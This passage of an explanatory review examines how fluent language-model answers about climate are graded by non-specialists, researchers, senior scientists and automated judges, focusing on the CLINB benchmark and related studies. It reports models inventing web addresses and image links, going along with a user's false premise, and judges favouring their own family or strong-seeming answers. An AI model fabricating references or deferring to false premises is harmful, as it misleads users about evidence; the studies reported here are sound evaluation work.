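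Experiments support parts of this account. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the explanations that accompanied answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers trusted an answer less when the explanation began by saying that the model was uncertain. Leaving out that uncertainty therefore leads readers to trust an answer more than they should.

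A good first impression can also raise marks for unrelated qualities, which researchers call a halo effect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, that this affects graders even when they mark each criterion separately. A grader who likes the clear prose of the ice-age answer might give it a 4 for completeness without considering what is missing. The raters in the climate study evidently resisted the effect somewhat, since their marks for clarity and completeness differed by well over a point, but they had critiques to guide them.

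The most direct evidence about climate comes from *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026). US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate, then rated how credible its responses were. Their own characteristics mattered most, with higher ratings from people who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. After accounting for these differences, Wang found that people also rated responses as more credible when they had a more positive tone and greater semantic richness (roughly, more content).

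This fits the idea that people take tone and detail as signs of knowledge, but it is weak support. Wang measured the style of each conversation rather than assigning it, so people who already trusted ChatGPT may have asked questions that drew richer replies. Richer replies may also have deserved more trust. Wang measured whether people believed ChatGPT, not whether they could tell a good answer from a poor one.

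*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen, 2026) reports an experiment that controlled the wording. It showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate, some with one of seven persuasion techniques added. Overall, the techniques backfired, mainly by making people agree less with true statements. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false statements, but appeals to authority increased agreement with false statements relative to true ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Readers evidently notice crude rhetoric, but a chatbot's answer is usually polite and refers to experts, so it may not make them suspicious.

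The chat format itself may make an answer seem more credible. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, found that people judged information more credible when it came as a conversation than as an encyclopedia entry. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found no such difference overall, but people found false texts more credible as a chatbot conversation than as an article. Warning people may not help much. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, told some of 508 participants that a chatbot's training data was of uncertain quality, but this had no significant effect on their trust in it.

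All of these studies tested ordinary readers. A grader whose job is to find faults will read more carefully, but even a careful reader needs to know the subject to notice that orbital cycles are missing.

### Fluent answers from fringe physics

Collins and colleagues tested the same idea in an extreme form. They built two customised versions of ChatGPT, using GPT-5.1, and gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative scientific views. Most viXra authors are qualified scientists who can write in the standard style. The researchers instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream research. One version answered questions about gravitational waves, and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces.

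Two physicists chose the papers, wrote the questions and marked the answers out of ten. They gave ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 on every question and the customised versions close to zero.

For example, physicists don't know whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant. The customised version answered that one does, and listed ten explanations under numbered headings, each with a named author and a year. The answer was detailed, structured and confident, and its sources exist and make the claims it reports. It would pass a check that covered only whether a real source supports each statement. Citations are not enough unless someone who knows the field also judges whether the sources are any good.

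Collins and colleagues say there is no reason to think that lay users could see the difference, and that the non-physicists among them could not have done so without help. But they tested no lay readers, and they describe the work as a demonstration. The claim about non-physicists can hardly apply to Collins himself on gravitational waves, since he is a sociologist who has spent 45 years among the scientists who detect them. A careful outsider might also have suspected the answer about the fine-structure constant. It gives ten different origins for a single number, and one of them puts the inverse of the constant at 136.85, when the measured value is about 137.04.

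Their less formal test of ordinary models is closer to what graders face. They asked several models to write up the discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None recognised that the detector couldn't have picked up such a system. An editor who didn't know these limits would have received a well-written paper about an impossible event. The prompt had presented the discovery as real, so part of the problem may be the models' tendency to go along with a user's false premise.

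### Expert and lay readers of the same text

The clearest test of whether non-specialists overrate fluent answers is to have them and experts judge the same texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did this with literary prose by people and by language models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay judges preferred it 44.0% of the time. Experts also explained their choices at greater length and pointed to particular lines more often. One lay judge complained about the sentence length in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences.

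After further training on books, the models did much better, with experts preferring the AI writing 62.2% of the time and lay judges 68.9%. The models may have become better writers or learned the features that experts look for, and in fiction it is hard to tell which. A climate answer can suit an expert's taste and still be wrong about hurricanes, so expert graders also need to check its content.

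Reports with references are closer to climate answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that write reports from documents they retrieve. One covered more of the items in the rubric, but assessors preferred the other on 13 of 17 topics. The preferred reports were easier to read according to the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of US schooling a text requires:

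grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The preferred reports had an average reading grade level of 15.7, roughly that of a university student, while the fuller reports averaged 22.2, beyond any normal course of study. If their words were equally long, the fuller reports' sentences would average about 17 more words. The preferred reports were also usually shorter and cited fewer sources, so the comparison doesn't show that readability caused the preference. The assessors weren't necessarily wrong, because being hard to read is a real fault in a report. But their overall preference was a poor guide to which report covered more.

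Research training in a neighbouring subject may not be enough to grade an answer well. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) showed graders the passages where their judgement differed from a model's and let them change their minds. They adopted the model's judgement more often when the topic was further from their specialty. The researchers tested only ten questions in each of two groups, and chose those with the most disagreement, so the test can't show how common this is. Adopting the model's judgement was also reasonable when its explanation was good.

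### From filler to unsupported detail

Generic filler is a smaller problem in newer models. Huebscher and colleagues published CLINB in November 2025, and the informal summary of their automated judge's notes listed depth, nuance, facts and numbers among the strengths of GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. It listed support for claims as a weakness of o3, and some of the models' references did not exist. The comparison with 2023 isn't exact, because CLINB allowed 500 words instead of four sentences, which left much more room for detail.

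This change makes weak answers harder to recognise. Even a reader who knows nothing about ice ages might notice that the 2023 answer gives no figures. A newer model could write that the next ice age is at least 50,000 years away and cite a paper on a different subject. The sentence would be true and specific and would look like a specialist's work, but the paper would not support it. Asking another model to check may not catch the error, since even the best models in the UNESCO and University College London study often misjudged whether evidence supported a claim.

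Non-specialists can check whether a cited paper exists and contains the figure of 50,000 years. They are less likely to know whether other researchers accept that figure, or that it depends on carbon dioxide staying above 300 parts per million.

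## Expert-written rubrics and automated judges

A scientist who knows that the 50,000-year figure depends on carbon dioxide levels can write this condition into a rubric for other graders and language models to apply, which can save a lot of time. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, experts needed about five hours to grade six models' answers to one question, at about 7,500 words per answer. CLINB's answers are far shorter, but graders still have to check the claims and references.

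### From chatbot questions to rubrics

CLINB's questions come from the logs of ChatClimate, a chatbot that draws on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The senior scientists chose about 30 questions on each of six topics, including extreme weather, emissions scenarios and climate finance. About 36% of the questions have settled answers in authoritative sources, 35% need technical sophistication, and 29% are ones researchers still debate.

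Huebscher and colleagues then collected answers for people to compare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an outline, a person edited it, the model turned it into a draft, and the person edited that too. Each question had at least three of these hybrid answers. The researchers added one answer that the model wrote using web search, without human editing, and another that it made by merging the rest. This gave 1,330 candidate answers.

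Next, people chose the better answer in each pair and marked the ways in which it was better. They made 8,654 choices, or about two per pair. The 40 researchers made 70% of them, and 17 people who lead public workshops on climate made the rest.

Two votes are too few to decide which of two answers is better, so the team combined all the votes on a question into a graph. Each answer is a point, and arrows between the points show which answer was preferred and how often. The team then ranked the answers with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for web pages. Beating an answer that beats many others counts for more than beating a weak one.

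A hybrid answer came top on 70% of questions, but this doesn't show that human editing helped, because picking winners at random would have produced a hybrid about as often. The number of comparisons that the automated judge later made implies just under 200 questions, so each had between six and seven candidates on average, and all but two of those were hybrids.

Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the answers, votes and graph for each question and drafted a rubric, along with a "cheat sheet" of essential points and common mistakes. The senior scientists revised both. They found the drafts impressive, but sometimes lacking in depth or missing important details. For example, the draft for a question about limiting warming to a certain level left out overshoot scenarios, in which the temperature passes the limit and later falls back. Some drafts were also overconfident, because published research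 over-represents positive findings, and contained too little scrutiny of whether the question made sense.

### A popular answer with the wrong component

The question about the CESM1 Large Ensemble shows how a rubric can improve on a vote. The user asked how the ensemble works and which global climate models it contains, not realizing that it contains only one. Scientists ran that model dozens of times with tiny differences in the starting temperatures, so the spread between runs shows how much the climate varies by chance. The model does have separate components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice.

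Graders disagreed so much about the answers that a chain of preferences led from any one to any other and back. Answer 10, which got the most votes, was among those that named CAM4 instead of CAM5 as the atmospheric component. At least one grader had pointed out the confusion between the two versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made technical accuracy a separate criterion from how well an answer explained the method. It also added a criterion for images, partly because some answers described CAM5 beside a diagram of CAM4.

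When graders vote on an answer, one who notices a mistake has no more influence than one who misses it. Once the mistake is listed in the rubric, it counts against every answer that contains it. A grader's mistaken remark would affect scores just as widely if it were added to the rubric, so scientists have good reason to check the draft rubrics.

This account comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's own explanation of how it wrote the rubric. Models sometimes describe their work inaccurately, so the explanation isn't proof that the grader's remark led to the criterion. Huebscher and colleagues don't report how Answer 10 scored under the finished rubric.

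### How the judge compares two answers

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the automated judge. It receives a question, two anonymous answers, the rubric, the cheat sheet and some general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. It scores both answers from 0 to 10 on each criterion, gives its reasons and chooses a winner. Its instructions are to give the question's rubric the most weight and to disregard style unless the presentation has serious flaws.

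A language model's choice can depend on which answer comes first, so the judge compares each pair three times in each order. An answer needs a majority of the six verdicts to win. The 4,147 comparisons therefore took almost 25,000 verdicts.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of a judge reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three verdicts will be right 78% of the time. But a judge that overrates tables will probably overrate them every time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority voting helped consistently, but with diminishing returns.

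The judge also receives the results of a software check on whether each web address in an answer leads to a working page. Pages behind a paywall count as working. The judge must treat facts that rely on a broken link, and key facts that have no reference, as missing from the answer.

In one comparison, the judge preferred a hybrid answer, though the senior scientists had preferred the model's answer for its clarity and style. The question was which data and tools are best for modelling and disclosing climate risk. The model's answer mentioned uncertainty only briefly at the end, and the judge gave it 5.0 on acknowledging the challenges. The hybrid had a paragraph on missing data, uncertainty and tools with undisclosed assumptions, and it got 9.5. Two of the seven references in the model's answer had broken links, compared with one of seven in the hybrid.

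This case doesn't show as clearly as Huebscher and colleagues suggest that the judge put scientific content ahead of style. To reach the top band on another criterion, an answer had to name the main frameworks for disclosing climate risk. The model's answer named one and explained it, with a working link, but the hybrid named none. The model's two broken links were for real documents, a disclosure standard and a set of scenarios for central banks, so ignoring everything they support is a harsh penalty for an incorrect URL. The check also doesn't compare the linked page with the claim, so a working link to a page on the wrong subject would have passed.

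### What the ranking depends on

The judge ranked GPT-5 first with 1,150 points and Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1,135, a gap too small to tell which was better. OpenAI's o3 had 1,018 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 969. The hybrid answers came fifth with 945, although the team had entered only the top-ranked hybrid for each question. Claude Sonnet 4 had 915 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 868. GPT-5's lead over the hybrids implies that it would win about 76% of comparisons with them.

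Huebscher and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of the judge one at a time. The plain prompt contains only the question of which answer is better.

| System | Full judge | Plain prompt | No penalty for bad evidence | No rubrics | Unrevised rubrics | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1157 | 1314 | 1230 | 1185 | 1143 | 1096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1144 | 1094 | 1087 | 1165 | 1145 | 1139 |
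| o3 | 1019 | 1504 | 1321 | 1016 | 1021 | 1011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 968 | 1037 | 1055 | 955 | 970 | 962 |
| Hybrid answers | 945 | 567 | 749 | 869 | 946 | 1010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 908 | 740 | 777 | 936 | 919 | 917 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 860 | 744 | 781 | 873 | 857 | 866 |

With the plain prompt, o3's Elo score rose from 1,019 to 1,504 and the hybrids' fell from 945 to 567. Elo scores have no fixed zero, so the 50% increase the researchers report for o3 means little. Expected win rates show the change more clearly. Under the full judge, o3 should beat a hybrid answer about 60% of the time, compared with 99.5% under the plain prompt, even though the answers and the judge model are the same.

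The researchers attribute this to biases that the full instructions limit, such as favouring style over substance and preferring text written by AI. The hybrids' low score fits both explanations. The full judge also rated o3 by far the highest for presentation, partly because of its clear tables.

Removing only the penalty for bad evidence moved every system's score in the same direction as the plain prompt did, by about two-thirds as much on average. o3 gained the most. It had invented about a quarter of its web addresses, so many of its claims counted again without the penalty.

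By comparison, removing the rubrics changed scores by 26 points on average, and using the unrevised drafts changed them by only 5. CLINB's ranking therefore depends much more on a link check, which requires no knowledge of climate science, than on rubrics that took thousands of human comparisons to build.

Rubrics could still matter more for individual answers than for the ranking. A rubric could change many verdicts without moving the averages much, if the changes mostly cancelled out. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found a similar contrast among three automated judges. Their rankings of 32 models had a correlation of 0.99, but for individual answers the correlation was 0.72.

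Huebscher and colleagues did see a difference in the judge's reasoning. The rubric helped the judge recognise correct science but also made it less likely to follow the rule on evidence. It often gave high marks to claims that matched the rubric but had no valid reference, whereas it was stricter about ignoring unsupported claims when it had no rubric.

### What the scientists' revision added

Huebscher and colleagues point out that the unrevised rubrics already contained a lot of expert knowledge, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted them from answers that experts had edited and compared. The senior scientists then made only minor improvements. The experiment tests the value of that final revision, so it can't show whether a model could write good rubrics without experts.

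A ranking is also a poor way to detect the kind of improvement the scientists made to the rubric. If none of the seven systems mentions overshoot scenarios, adding them to the rubric lowers every system's marks but doesn't change their order. The addition would still matter for judging whether any of the answers was good enough, or for comparing them with a better model's answer that did mention overshoot.

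*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics more directly, using 105 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written rubrics. Three models wrote their own rubrics after seeing only the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions, then edited each answer as little as possible to satisfy every item in a model-written rubric. If these rubrics captured what the experts wanted, the edited answers should also have met more of the items in the experts' rubrics.

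The model-written rubrics were useful for detecting when an answer got worse, but they were poor guides to improving a good answer. Answers edited to meet rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5 met a net 11% of the expert items they had previously failed. With rubrics from the other two models, the gain was not clearly above zero. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the model-written rubrics, they lost 55% to 70% of the expert items they had met before.

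*RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed their detailed clinical criteria. CLINB's drafts were probably better, since the drafting model had experts' answers and votes. Even so, a scientist's additions to a rubric are most likely to matter for the best climate answers, which will become more common as models improve.

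Clearer wording doesn't seem to make up for missing knowledge. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics that five automated judges disagreed about most. The rewrites made no detectable difference to how well the judges agreed with expert ratings.

Experts changed much more in a later project by many of the people behind CLINB. Buck and colleagues had 13 climate scientists work with Gemini on an assessment of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat around the Atlantic. The evidence on whether it could collapse is conflicting. The scientists kept most of what Gemini wrote but contributed 58% of the final report, and sometimes found that Gemini had missed important caveats. Writing a report is different from writing a rubric, but this suggests that the scientists' revisions would matter most on the 29%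 of CLINB questions that researchers still debate. An average over all the questions could hide such an effect.

### Invented references and images

Huebscher and colleagues tested the models with web search switched off, but the prompt required a valid web address for every reference. The models invented between 10% and 25% of the addresses. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the most references and had the highest share with working addresses. When the researchers required images, the models invented between 50% and 80% of the image links.

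These rates partly reflect the test conditions. A scientist without internet access would name the paper and leave out the address, but the prompt didn't allow that. Inventing an address is still worse than admitting that one isn't available.

More recent figures for models with web access are lower. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses from ten systems against a web archive. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The 5% to 18% range is the better comparison with CLINB, because CLINB's link check couldn't distinguish pages that had disappeared from pages that had never existed. When three models could use a link checker and correct their own answers, fewer than 1% of their links were broken.

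Broken links are therefore becoming a solvable problem, but fixing them would make CLINB's judge less useful. The penalty for broken links did a lot to reduce the judge's strong preference for o3, and it no longer applies if every link works. A replacement would have to check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. This is much harder, and up to half of the sources in CLINB were inaccessible, for example because of paywalls.

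### Rubrics fit the answers they came from

Removing the rubrics lowered the hybrid answers' score by 76 points, far more than any other system's score changed. Claude Sonnet 4 overtook them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drew level with them. The rubrics came from hybrid answers and answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the rubrics add detail mainly when the judge is marking answers of that kind. A rubric can include a warning about CAM4 because some candidates named it. If GPT-5 makes a subtler mistake about how the runs differ, the rubric may not cover it because no candidate made that mistake.

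The rubrics may also have favoured the hybrids. In the climate-risk example, the top band for acknowledging challenges includes problems with the "transparency and comparability of tools", and the hybrid answer discusses "the transparency and comparability of the tools". Gemini 2.5 Pro had read the candidate answers before drafting the rubric, so it may well have taken the phrase from this one. An answer that covered equally important problems missing from the rubric would have looked less complete.

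The 76 points could therefore reflect more accurate marking, an unfair advantage or both. Scientists could test this by writing a second set of rubrics without seeing any of the answers. If the hybrids kept their gain, the gain would be more likely to reflect their quality.

Huebscher and colleagues recommend updating the rubrics as better models appear. This would add new mistakes and strengths, but it would also change the standard, so the judge would have to regrade older answers to keep the scores comparable.

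No one seems to have published CLINB results for the leading models of 2026. The researchers have released the questions and prompts, but the materials they list don't include the rubrics. An outside team could ask newer models the same questions but would probably have to write its own rubrics, and its scores would not be directly comparable with the originals.

### A Gemini judge in a Google study

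Google DeepMind led the study, and Gemini models were used in almost every step. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the hybrid answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics, judged the answers and was one of the systems tested.

Models acting as judges may overrate their own answers or those of related models, a bias called self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that rubrics don't prevent this. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In a separate test with instructions that software could check, it was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers, as CLINB's judge does, than when they marked each answer against a rubric. The judges included Google's Gemma models but not Gemini.

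CLINB's ranking shows no obvious self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers fourth, 181 points behind GPT-5, and it strongly preferred o3 even with the plain prompt. A small bias could still have affected Gemini's position, since it finished only 24 points ahead of the hybrids.

The researchers tried only one other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored GPT-5 lower by 61 points and the hybrids higher by 65. Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because Flash's own answers gained only 6 points. Huebscher and colleagues say that Flash often failed to discount claims with invalid references, but that can't be the main reason for these changes, because removing the penalty for bad evidence raised GPT-5's score and lowered the hybrids' scores.

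The judge may also show a halo effect. GPT-5 provided no image links, yet the judge rated it higher for images than o3, which did provide them. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the judge is less likely to penalise an answer that is strong in other ways.

Using judges from several companies would help with some of these problems. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some bias remained. But judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on questions about culture. Agreement between models and people reached 88% of the level among the people for task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria.

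### Automated judges in medicine and law

Judges do better when each item in a rubric is a specific yes-or-no question. For *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians wrote 184 such criteria for five difficult cases. Three automated judges each made 552 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They agreed with the clinicians 92.8% to 94.6% of the time, well above the agreement of about 62% that a judge would have reached by marking every criterion "not met". The judges' agreement may be slightly inflated, because the clinicians reconsidered their decision whenever at least two of the judges disagreed with it.

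The answers met every criterion for style but only 32% to 42% of the most important criteria. Judges with a detailed rubric can therefore give low marks to well-presented answers that fail the most important criteria. The figures don't measure how models do on ordinary medical questions, because the researchers kept only cases where the models' average score was below 60%.

Agreement was lower in law. In *LexRubric* (2026), an automated judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.589. Some noise in checking individual items is common even for advanced models, according to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*

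Almost any judge can check whether an answer names CAM5, but CLINB's rubrics also include vaguer criteria, such as whether a discussion of uncertainty is "sophisticated". Scientists could split many of these criteria into narrower items, such as whether an answer states that all the runs use the same model. This would also give each answer its own score, which Elo can't do. But some qualities would be hard to capture this way, such as whether an answer weighs conflicting evidence correctly.

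## How grades differ between non-specialists, researchers and leading scientists

Judging whether an answer weighs conflicting evidence correctly still requires a person, and the grade may depend on how much that person knows. People with three levels of training graded answers for CLINB, which allows some comparisons between the levels.

### Who graded the answers

The least specialised group was 17 climate educators, who run workshops for Climate Fresk, an organisation that explains IPCC reports to the public. According to Huebscher and colleagues, nine had doctorates, ten had written or co-written a scientific paper, and 15 had read at least one IPCC summary for policymakers. However, they generally lacked research experience in the specific topics of the questions.

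The other two groups were the 40 researchers and the six senior academics, who are also co-authors of the study. One of the six is an expert in climate finance, not a climate scientist.

CLINB therefore can't show directly whether members of the public accept shallow work. The groups also graded different answers. Educators and researchers both compared the candidate answers used to develop the rubrics, but only researchers and senior scientists graded the tested models' answers, including those of GPT-5 and Claude.

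### First or last

The researchers compared 1,976 pairs of answers from five systems, with three researchers voting on each pair. The senior scientists later regraded 72 of these pairs.

| System | Researchers | Senior scientists | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1115 ± 20 | 1149 ± 111 | 1135 ± 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1015 ± 18 | 943 ± 144 | 969 ± 18 |
| Hybrid answers | 1015 ± 20 | 910 ± 115 | 945 ± 18 |
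| o3 | 950 ± 20 | 959 ± 114 | 1018 ± 18 |
| GPT-5 | 906 ± 18 | 1040 ± 115 | 1150 ± 19 |

The researchers ranked GPT-5 last, while the judge ranked it level with Claude at the top. Claude should win about 77% of its comparisons with GPT-5 according to the researchers' ratings, but GPT-5 should win about 52% according to the judge's. GPT-5 should beat the hybrid answers, which a person had edited from a weaker model's draft, 35% of the time according to the researchers' ratings and 76% according to the judge's. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

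### Familiar style or missing pictures

Huebscher and colleagues suspect familiarity bias. The researchers had edited and compared hundreds of Gemini-drafted hybrids before grading GPT-5, so they may have got used to Gemini's style. GPT-5 writes more tersely and uses more mathematical notation. The team also mentions that GPT-5 and o3 lost marks for a lack of images, which the senior scientists considered less important.

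The researchers also recorded the ways in which each answer was better, and these ratings help to separate the two explanations:

| System | Knowledge | Presentation | References | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1067 | 1098 | 1244 | 862 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 970 | 1062 | 1043 | 1042 |
| Hybrid answers | 831 | 922 | 842 | 1486 |
| o3 | 1078 | 935 | 808 | 716 |
| GPT-5 | 975 | 902 | 970 | 633 |

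The researchers rated GPT-5 well ahead of the hybrids on knowledge, with an expected win rate of 70%, and also preferred its references. Yet they chose the hybrids overall about two times in three. Presentation explains little of this, because GPT-5 and the hybrids had nearly equal scores for it. The hybrids had a large lead only on images.

The presentation scores fit poorly with the familiarity explanation. The researchers knew the hybrids' style best but rated it only 20 points above GPT-5's. Familiarity may have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored well on presentation, but Claude scored higher even though the researchers had no special experience with its style.

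The researchers noticed that the hybrids were weaker on knowledge and picked them anyway, so they don't seem to have mistaken the hybrids for better science. Much of their disagreement with the judge may be about how much a good graph should count, which is a question of priorities rather than expertise. Someone using a public chatbot might well side with the researchers.

The knowledge ratings from people with research training may be rough. The best and worst systems were 247 points apart on knowledge, 436 on references and 853 on images. Huebscher and colleagues suggest that checking every technical detail of an advanced answer takes too long, whereas it is easy to see whether the answer includes an image. If so, even these raters were partly grading how knowledgeable the answers seemed.

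A direct test of familiarity bias would be easy to design. Researchers who had never worked with Gemini could grade the same pairs, once with the images and once without.

### Seventy-two contested comparisons

Huebscher and colleagues say that the senior scientists agreed with the judge, and both did rank the five systems in the same order, except that Claude and GPT-5 swapped places. But each system appeared in an average of only about 29 of the 72 comparisons. If the errors in the ratings are independent, the gap between two systems has a margin of error of about 160 points.

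The scientists put GPT-5 ahead of the hybrids by 130 points. The judge's 205-point lead for GPT-5 is within the margin of error of that result, but the researchers' result, which put GPT-5 109 points behind, is not. The scientists also preferred Claude to GPT-5 by 109 points, which is compatible with both the judge's near tie and the researchers' gap of 209 points. They therefore agreed with the judge that GPT-5 beats the hybrids, but their votes don't settle which model was best.

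Even the first of these conclusions is shaky, because all 72 comparisons came from pairs on which the researchers and the judge had disagreed. Some must have been close calls, in which two researchers outvoted a third, and a new panel of researchers might have reversed those verdicts too. Having other researchers regrade the same 72 pairs would show how much seniority contributed to the reversals.

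It would also help to know in how many of the 72 comparisons the scientists agreed with the judge, but the study reports only the ratings. Scientists who picked winners at random would agree with the judge in 28 to 44 comparisons about 95% of the time, so 45 or more would suggest agreement beyond chance.

The senior scientists are also not independent of the judge, since they revised the rubrics it uses. Agreement between them suggests that the judge applies the scientists' standards, as its designers intended, but is weaker evidence that the researchers were wrong. In the climate-risk comparison, the scientists chose an answer for its clarity and style, so good presentation can influence even senior scientists.

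### Educators as graders and as editors

The candidate answers, some of which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote alone, allow a direct comparison of educators and researchers.

| Source of the answer | Rated by researchers | Rated by educators |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by educators | 1048 ± 24 | 1050 ± 38 |
| Written by the model with web search | 1023 ± 16 | 1066 ± 29 |
| Merged by the model | 997 ± 19 | 1062 ± 26 |
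| Edited by researchers | 1013 ± 13 | 984 ± 20 |

Judged by the full range of their scores, the educators distinguished between types of answer slightly more than the researchers did. Their scores span 82 points, compared with 51 for the researchers. This means the educators' favourite type of answer should beat their least favourite 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the researchers. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the educators were worse at telling good answers from bad, because their scores are close together. This is true of the educators' top three scores, which are only 16 points apart.

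The spread of a grader's scores is a poor measure of the grader's skill. A grader who always preferred the longer answer would produce a wide spread without knowing any science. Scores can also be close because the answers are equally good, and large differences between individual answers do not show up in these four averages.

The table does show that the educators would choose a merged answer over a researcher's edited one about 61% of the time, compared with about 48% for the researchers. The educators may have valued the wider coverage of the merged answers or missed errors in them. No senior scientist graded these pairs, so there is no way to tell.

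Researchers rated answers edited by educators above those edited by fellow researchers, though the 35-point gap implies a win rate of only 55%. Educators' hybrids also did better than researchers' in the later comparisons with the test models. Educators had edited 8% of the hybrids in those comparisons but 13% of the winning ones, which makes an educator's hybrid about 1.7 times as likely to win as a researcher's. However, 8% amounts to only about 16 questions.

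The educators also put more work into their answers, writing more annotations, running more searches and adding more evidence by hand. Huebscher and colleagues suggest that the educators' motivation made up for their shallower knowledge. This is plausible, but the group had nine doctorates, so it is not a good test of the effect of motivation alone.

Someone who edits answers well won't necessarily grade them well. An editor can look things up, leave out claims that seem doubtful and keep to familiar subjects, but a grader has to assess whatever the answer contains, including mistakes on subjects they have never studied. For example, an educator could write a sound answer about the CESM1 Large Ensemble by copying the name of its atmospheric component from a good source, and still not notice the wrong name in someone else's answer.

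### Planted faults and majority votes

Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 deliberately faulty answers, which make it possible to measure how many mistakes graders miss. Preferences can't be used for this, because nobody knows how many mistakes the compared answers contain. Three raters marked each faulty answer without help, and three marked it using critiques from GPT-4.

| Faults caught by | Without critiques | With critiques |
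|---|---|---|
| At least one rater | 25 (83%) | 28 (93%) |
| At least two raters | 18 (60%) | 23 (77%) |
| All three raters | 10 (33%) | 13 (43%) |

These figures can also show how good a single rater was. Suppose every rater has the same chance *p* of catching any fault, and that one rater's success has no bearing on another's. All three catch it with probability p³, and exactly two catch it with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that a majority catches it is the sum of these:

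3p² − 2p³

For the majority to catch 60% of faults, *p* has to be about 57%. For 77%, it has to be about 69%.

The table also gives the average directly, without any assumption about independence. A fault that all three raters caught appears in all three rows, and one that two caught appears in two, so adding up a column gives the total number of catches. The total is 53 out of a possible 90 (59%) without critiques and 64 (71%) with them.

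The individual rates are close to those from the formula, but the raters were not independent. If they had been, and each had a 59% chance of catching any given fault, about 6 of the 30 faults would have been caught by all three raters and about 28 by at least one. The actual numbers were 10 and 25. The raters tended to miss the same faults because some were easy for everyone and others were hard. As a result, an unaided majority did hardly better than the average rater (60% against 59%).

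Adding raters wouldn't help much. Even if each rater independently had a 57% chance of catching a fault, a majority of five would catch only 62% of the faults. It would take about 29 raters to match three who had critiques. Since real raters miss the same faults, the number needed is probably higher.

When *p* is below one half, a majority vote is less likely to catch a fault than a single rater. If each rater has a 40% chance of catching a fault, a majority of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32% of the time. Graders who know enough to see the problem tend to be outvoted by those who don't. In the unaided test, seven of the faults were each caught by only one rater, so a majority verdict would have missed all seven.

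Scientific faults may well fall in this range. The rating form lists 30 specific kinds of fault, 15 of which concern style, clarity, language or tone. Bulian and colleagues planted 30 faults from this list, probably one of each kind, so half of the test probably required little or no knowledge of climate. If unaided raters caught 80% of the faults in presentation, they would have caught only 38% of the scientific ones to average 59% overall, and a majority of three would have caught about 32% of the scientific ones. The 80% is a guess, as the study doesn't break down the results this way, but a breakdown would be more informative than the overall figure.

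Flagging an answer for a specialist whenever any rater finds a fault would avoid the problem with majorities. This rule would have caught 25 of the 30 faults without critiques. It would also produce more false alarms, but the test can't measure how many because it contained no faultless answers.

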